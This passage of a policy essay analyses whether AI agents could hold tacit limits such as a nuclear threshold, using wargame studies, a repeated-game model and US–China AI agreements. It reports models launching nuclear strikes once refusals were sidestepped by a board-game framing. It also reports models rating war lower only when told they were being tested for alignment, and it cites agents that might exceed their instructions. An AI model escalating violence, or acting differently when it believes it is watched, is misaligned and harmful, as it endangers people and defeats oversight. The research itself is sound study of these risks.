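The first three models launched less often when they had less to gain from it, as we would expect if they were judging whether crossing was worthwhile. GPT-5.2 launched every time in English, but in Payne's games it never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and in the benchmark it almost never recommended nuclear use. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly. Touchent also told the models that their leaders expected them to win. GPT-5.2 may therefore have launched only because it was playing a game.

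The language effect came mainly from the language the model reasoned in. While winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 93 percent of the time when Touchent required it to reason in English about an English prompt, and 37 percent of the time when he required it to reason in Japanese about the same prompt. It also mentioned moral costs more often in Japanese, although the prompt did not mention them. Two copies of a model that reasoned in different languages might therefore disagree about whether a launch was acceptable, even if both recognised the limit.

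### Newer models and the effect of being tested

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) tested 20 mostly newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5. Each model rated its willingness to start a full-scale war from 0 to 100, given forecasts that varied in the chance of success, public support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost.

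The average rating was 20.7. When Chupilkin added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", every model's average fell, and the overall average dropped to 7.3. Without that sentence, the chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12. The models seem to weigh the costs and benefits of war, as the third explanation assumes, but they weigh them differently when told that their values are being tested. The forecasts did not include whether the other country would show restraint, so the experiment could not test the second explanation.

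A model may be more restrained than usual if it recognises a safety test, and less restrained if it thinks it is playing a board game. This makes it harder to predict real behaviour from any of these simulations.

### Telling the explanations apart

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a wargame in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, and argue that the source of such escalation is still unknown. A game like Payne's could help to find it with three additions:

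1. Before play, ask each model to name the action beyond which neither side will go, and reward it for giving the same answer as its opponent. Models that can't match do not share a line.
2. Tell some models, truthfully, that the opponent will never use nuclear weapons first but will always retaliate. A model that stops crossing the line when it knows this was probably acting from distrust.
3. Keep that assurance and vary how much there is to gain from crossing. A model that still crosses when the prize is large enough has judged it worthwhile.

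The assurance has to include retaliation. A model has less reason to strike first against an opponent with no nuclear weapons, like Beta, but striking is also safer.

People should also play the same game, because Payne had no human players and a game that rewards the higher rung on every turn might lead many people to cross the line too.

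## Would shared focal points be enough to hold a limit between AI agents?

Shared focal points could lead two AI agents to stop at the same place, but they would not make stopping worthwhile or bind the governments that deploy the agents. A limit could therefore fail between agents that agree perfectly about where it lies. The case for relying on shared focal points needs five premises:

- Both sides see the same line.
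- Each expects the other to see it and stop there.
- Each can tell when the other has crossed it.
- Restraint is worth more to each side than crossing.
- An agent's restraint binds those who deploy it.

All but the last apply equally to tacit limits between states.

### What salience can support

Shared salience helps agents most in recognizing the same limit. Models already distinguish nuclear from conventional weapons, both in crisis games and when giving advice. Limits on what the agents themselves may do are much less clear. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a proposal by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University that the US and China agree on what "meaningful human control" means. Otherwise, the two countries could use the phrase to justify quite different amounts of machine autonomy.

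Salience also helps each side expect the other to notice a line, but noticing a line doesn't ensure that either side will stop there. In Payne's nuclear crisis games, conflict accelerated when both sides were highly credible. If an agent correctly predicts that its opponent will escalate, it has a reason to escalate first. Predicting each other better helps hold a limit only when both sides intend to stop.

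Salience only partly helps in detecting when a limit has been crossed. A ban on all gas is easier to monitor than a ban on some gas, but when an agent breaks into a military network, the victim must work out who deployed it and whether they meant it to attack. Melanie Sisson of Brookings, who took part in the same US–China dialogue as Jiang, argues that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. A conspicuous limit doesn't help the victim determine which of these happened.

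Salience does not support the premises about payoffs or about binding governments. Crossing a line that is obvious to everyone can still be worthwhile, and a government can order an attack that its own agent advised against.

### What restraint is worth

A simple repeated game shows how much a clearer line can achieve. Each side gets 1 in every round in which both respect the limit. A side that crosses it gets 3 in that round, but unlimited conflict follows and both get 0 from then on. Both sides value a payoff in the next round at 0.9 times the same payoff now. In each round there is also a probability *e* that restraint ends because they misread the line, for example by mistaking a permitted act for a violation.

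Let *V* be the value of restraint. It pays 1 now, and with probability 1 − *e* the sides start the next round in the same position, so

*V* = 1 + 0.9(1 − *e*)*V*

which gives

*V* = 1/[1 − 0.9(1 − *e*)]

Restraint is better than crossing if *V* is more than 3, which requires *e* to be below about 0.26.

| Chance of misreading per round | Value of restraint | Value of crossing | Average rounds until a misreading |
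|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | no misreading |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 3 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3 | 3.3 |

A limit can be worth observing and still be very fragile. When *e* is 0.2, both sides do better by holding back, but a misreading ends their restraint in the fifth round on average.

Shared focal points could lower *e*, but they wouldn't change the payoffs. If the payoff from crossing were 5, *e* would have to be below about 0.11 for the limit to hold. If the payoff were more than 10, a side would do better to cross even if neither side ever misread anything. A known final round also removes the reason for restraint, as in the game where GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear strike on the last turn.

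The example assumes that the other side always notices a crossing. If it notices only with probability *q*, and play otherwise continues as before, crossing once gains 2 but carries a probability *q* of losing the value of future restraint, 0.9(1 − *e*)*V*. When *e* is 0.1, that value is about 4.3, so crossing is worthwhile unless *q* is at least 0.47. An agent could catch more violations by being quicker to treat acts as violations, but it would then also misread more innocent acts, which raises *e*.

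A higher limit can weaken a lower one. Suppose a crossing or a misreading leads to a second limit, which holds reliably and yields 0.3 a round, worth 3 in total. Crossing the lower limit is now worth 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7, and restraint is better only if *e* is below about 0.18. If models on both sides trust the firebreak Payne described between limited and all-out nuclear war, they may be more willing to use a nuclear weapon at all. Schelling thought enemies might respect a limit partly because they couldn't be sure of finding another in time if it broke.

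### Copies, rivals and commanders

Two copies of one model are the pair most likely to recognize the same limit and the easiest pair for a developer to test, but the results can be misleading. In Payne's simulation, GPT-5.2 played a restrained game against itself. A developer who had seen only that game might have concluded that the model respected a nuclear limit, and would not have learned how it behaved with a deadline or a different opponent.

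Even copies of the same model may place the limit differently when they advise different countries, as models did for North Korea and the United States in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues.

Adversaries seem more likely to use models from different developers. Such models match each other less often than copies of the same model do, and they may give the same signal opposite meanings, as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 did in Cat and Dog. Rival developers would need to test their models against each other, preferably in the languages and roles their governments would use them in.

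Neither kind of agreement between models helps much when a model faces human commanders. The model might regard a limited nuclear strike as within the limit, while a human opponent may see the same strike as the end of all restraint. Every copy of the model could share its view and make the same mistake about the human.

An adversary could also exploit an agent whose stopping place is easy to predict. If the model is available to download, the adversary can test it on thousands of imaginary crises to find out which attacks provoke a response, then use any attack just short of that line. If the agent holds back whatever its opponent does, the adversary can cross the line as well. In the repeated game, crossing against an opponent that never responds would yield 3 in every round, for a total value of 30, compared with 10 for perfect mutual restraint.

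Payne's games contain something close to this. Against Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 lost all three games without a deadline but won all three with one. An opponent that had studied only the games without a deadline would have learned to exploit GPT-5.2's restraint and been unprepared for how it played with one. For a limit to hold, other agents must be able to predict where an agent will stop and how it will respond if they cross the limit, and neither can change unnoticed when circumstances do.

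### When machines act first

Speed makes misreadings more dangerous because agents can exchange many moves before a person intervenes. If two agents misread the limit once in a thousand exchanges on average, the chance of at least one misreading is about 1 percent over ten exchanges, but about 97 percent over an hour at one exchange per second. The agents would hardly discount a payoff due one second later, so restraint would still look worthwhile in the repeated game, even though it probably wouldn't last the hour.

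In a 2020 RAND wargame, players used AI and autonomous systems in a conflict, and the systems' speed led to inadvertent escalation. Players also signalled resolve and commitment by changing how much autonomy they gave their systems. RAND's researchers expected machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially signals of de-escalation. That would seriously weaken a tacit limit, because an agent has to recognise when its opponent is trying to stop. But the exercise was exploratory and predates current language model agents, so it doesn't show how often they would misread these signals.

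Autonomy settings seem a poor signal anyway. A rival might not be able to see the setting, and if it could, it might read a switch to full autonomy as a warning, a bluff or preparation for an attack. Like the light in Cat and Dog, the signal works only if both sides already know what it means.

American and Chinese scholars have both worried that combat could become too fast for humans to control. CNAS (2021) reports that some Chinese writers call this a battlefield "singularity", while some Americans call it "hyperwar". CNAS warns that people might then lose control of escalation and find it much harder to end a war. Ending a war usually requires a political decision about what to accept, and agents may have no authority to make that decision even if they exchange fire efficiently.

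Speed can also help. Hayden, Abel and colleagues (2020), writing about conflict in space, argue that AI could strengthen deterrence by helping decision-makers assess threats faster and more accurately. In the repeated game, a system that correctly identified a malfunction before anyone retaliated would lower *e*. Speed is dangerous when a system acts before anyone can check its assessment, so it matters a great deal whether governments use the time they save to deliberate or to fire sooner.

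### Whose restraint is it?

Governments have mostly promised to keep people in charge. In November 2024, the United States and China agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that China's account of the September 2026 summit in Washington applied the same idea to AI generally.

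The latest statement is wider but less precise. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) also quotes him as saying that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Involving a person is a weaker requirement than human control, and whether an action is "major" is a matter of degree. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

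None of these statements is a formal renunciation. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow machines that launch nuclear weapons on their own, but have not formally committed to forgoing such systems. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative agreements must turn the political principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards.

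Human control can make tacit limits between agents less reliable. If a commander can overrule an agent, the agent's stopping place doesn't bind the country, so even a rival who has studied the agent carefully doesn't know where the country will stop. Governments could make the agent's restraint binding by removing the commander's power to overrule it, but few would accept that, and a malfunction would be much harder to correct. Payne cites survey research by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automation can make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control. Automation might make restraint more credible for the same reason.

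A government may also disagree with its agent about where the limit lies. Elbridge Colby, the US under secretary of war for policy, said in August 2026 that the United States would focus on limited nuclear options that could help it manage escalation. An American agent that treated any nuclear use as the end of restraint would be following a different limit from the one its government was planning for, and its opponent would be wise to pay more attention to the government.

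Still, an AI's advice can matter even when people make the final decision. In an earlier paper, RAND researchers pointed out that an AI with no connection to nuclear launchers could advise humans on escalation. The political scientist James Johnson argues that such tools would be destabilising if they replaced human critical thinking, empathy and intuition. A tired commander with two minutes to decide might approve whatever the system recommends, and the formal right to refuse would then make little difference.

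Militaries already use AI in planning. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that the Pentagon used it to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, has also cited AI-directed strikes in that war as evidence that AI has moved from a supporting role to a key one. Neither statement identifies the systems as language models. In 2025, the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so the leading developers of language models are involved in military work. But the contracts don't show whether a model has advised anyone on escalation, or whether anyone followed its advice.

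Scharre and Depp add that nuclear operations have had a lower priority for the Pentagon than planning, intelligence and office work. Perry World House emphasises that AI affects military power more through organisations, including their training, doctrine and routines, than through what any one model can do. If so, the people who decide when a model's advice reaches a commander may influence a limit more than those who train the model.

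### Saying where the line is

Explicit agreements can do some things that shared focal points cannot. A published threshold can create a line where nothing stands out, a hotline can let one side explain an accident, and developers can give all their agents the same rule. If misreadings occurred in 30 percent of rounds, a hotline that cleared up half of them would raise the value of restraint in the repeated game from 2.7 to 4.3, making restraint better than crossing the line.

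Some agreements can also change the payoffs. If a reliable penalty reduced the gain from crossing the limit from 3 to 2, restraint would be worthwhile whenever *e* was below about 0.44. But the penalty has to be believable, and Lonergan notes that the new US–China arrangements have no means of verification or enforcement. She compares them with Cold War confidence-building measures, which aimed to make rivals more transparent to each other. Such measures could reduce accidental escalation but would do little to stop a government that had decided to cross the limit.

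China and the US agreed in September 2026 to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, though ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) says the Chinese statement gave few details. Bessent later said the dialogue on AI would include sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could be especially useful for limits between agents. If each side saw how the other's models handled the same simulated accident, it would have some evidence of what to expect from them, although either government could deploy a different model afterwards.

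Specialists disagree about whether the US and China should negotiate red lines now. Xiao, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, considers it critical to define them and have both sides recognise them. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that the next phase of talks can't reasonably be expected to produce agreed red lines on matters such as autonomous military escalation. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings with a narrow scope, modelled on an existing agreement about military encounters at sea. That seems sensible partly because officials who meet regularly can discover before an accident that they mean different things by "human control".

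Explicit agreements still benefit from salience. Jiang proposes that AI should never decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. Those prohibitions would be much easier to agree on, and to remember in a crisis, than a permitted level of autonomy for each kind of weapon. The 2024 statement on nuclear decisions has the same advantage over a promise about "major" actions. Negotiators can specify a complicated rule, but the officers and agents applying it may have only seconds to work out whether an opponent has broken it.

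### When nobody answers

The case for tacit limits is strongest where explicit arrangements fail, and political crises can close the channels that governments set up to manage them. During the 2023 spy balloon incident, the US defense secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis phone line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. The year before, China had suspended several military dialogues after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan.

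Even a government that wants to reply may be too slow. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in AsiaOne's report on the proposed safeguards, says Chinese officials do not want to communicate until the top leadership has settled on a response, which could take days. Automated cyber systems might exchange thousands of attacks in that time. They would have to rely on the limits their developers had built in and on what each could infer about the other.

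Messages that arrive may not be believed either. Retired Chinese military leaders told a researcher that they saw the US Defense Department's principles for ethical AI as a bad-faith attempt to avoid negotiations on autonomous weapons, according to CNAS (2022). An adversary that dismisses a promise as propaganda can still watch whether nuclear command systems keep working and whether attacks stop at a border. A record of restraint may persuade it when a declaration does not, although in a new kind of conflict there will be little record to judge by.

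A statement that the other side disbelieves can still help both sides coordinate, as the remark about the highest hill does in Schelling's parachute example, as long as nobody makes a competing proposal. Suppose a government publicly says its agents will never attack nuclear command systems, and its rival calls this a lie. If a crisis later leaves both sides desperate for a limit, they will both know which one has been suggested. For that limit to hold, the rival still has to prefer it to a wider war, and the rival's forces have to be able to tell that the agents are observing it.
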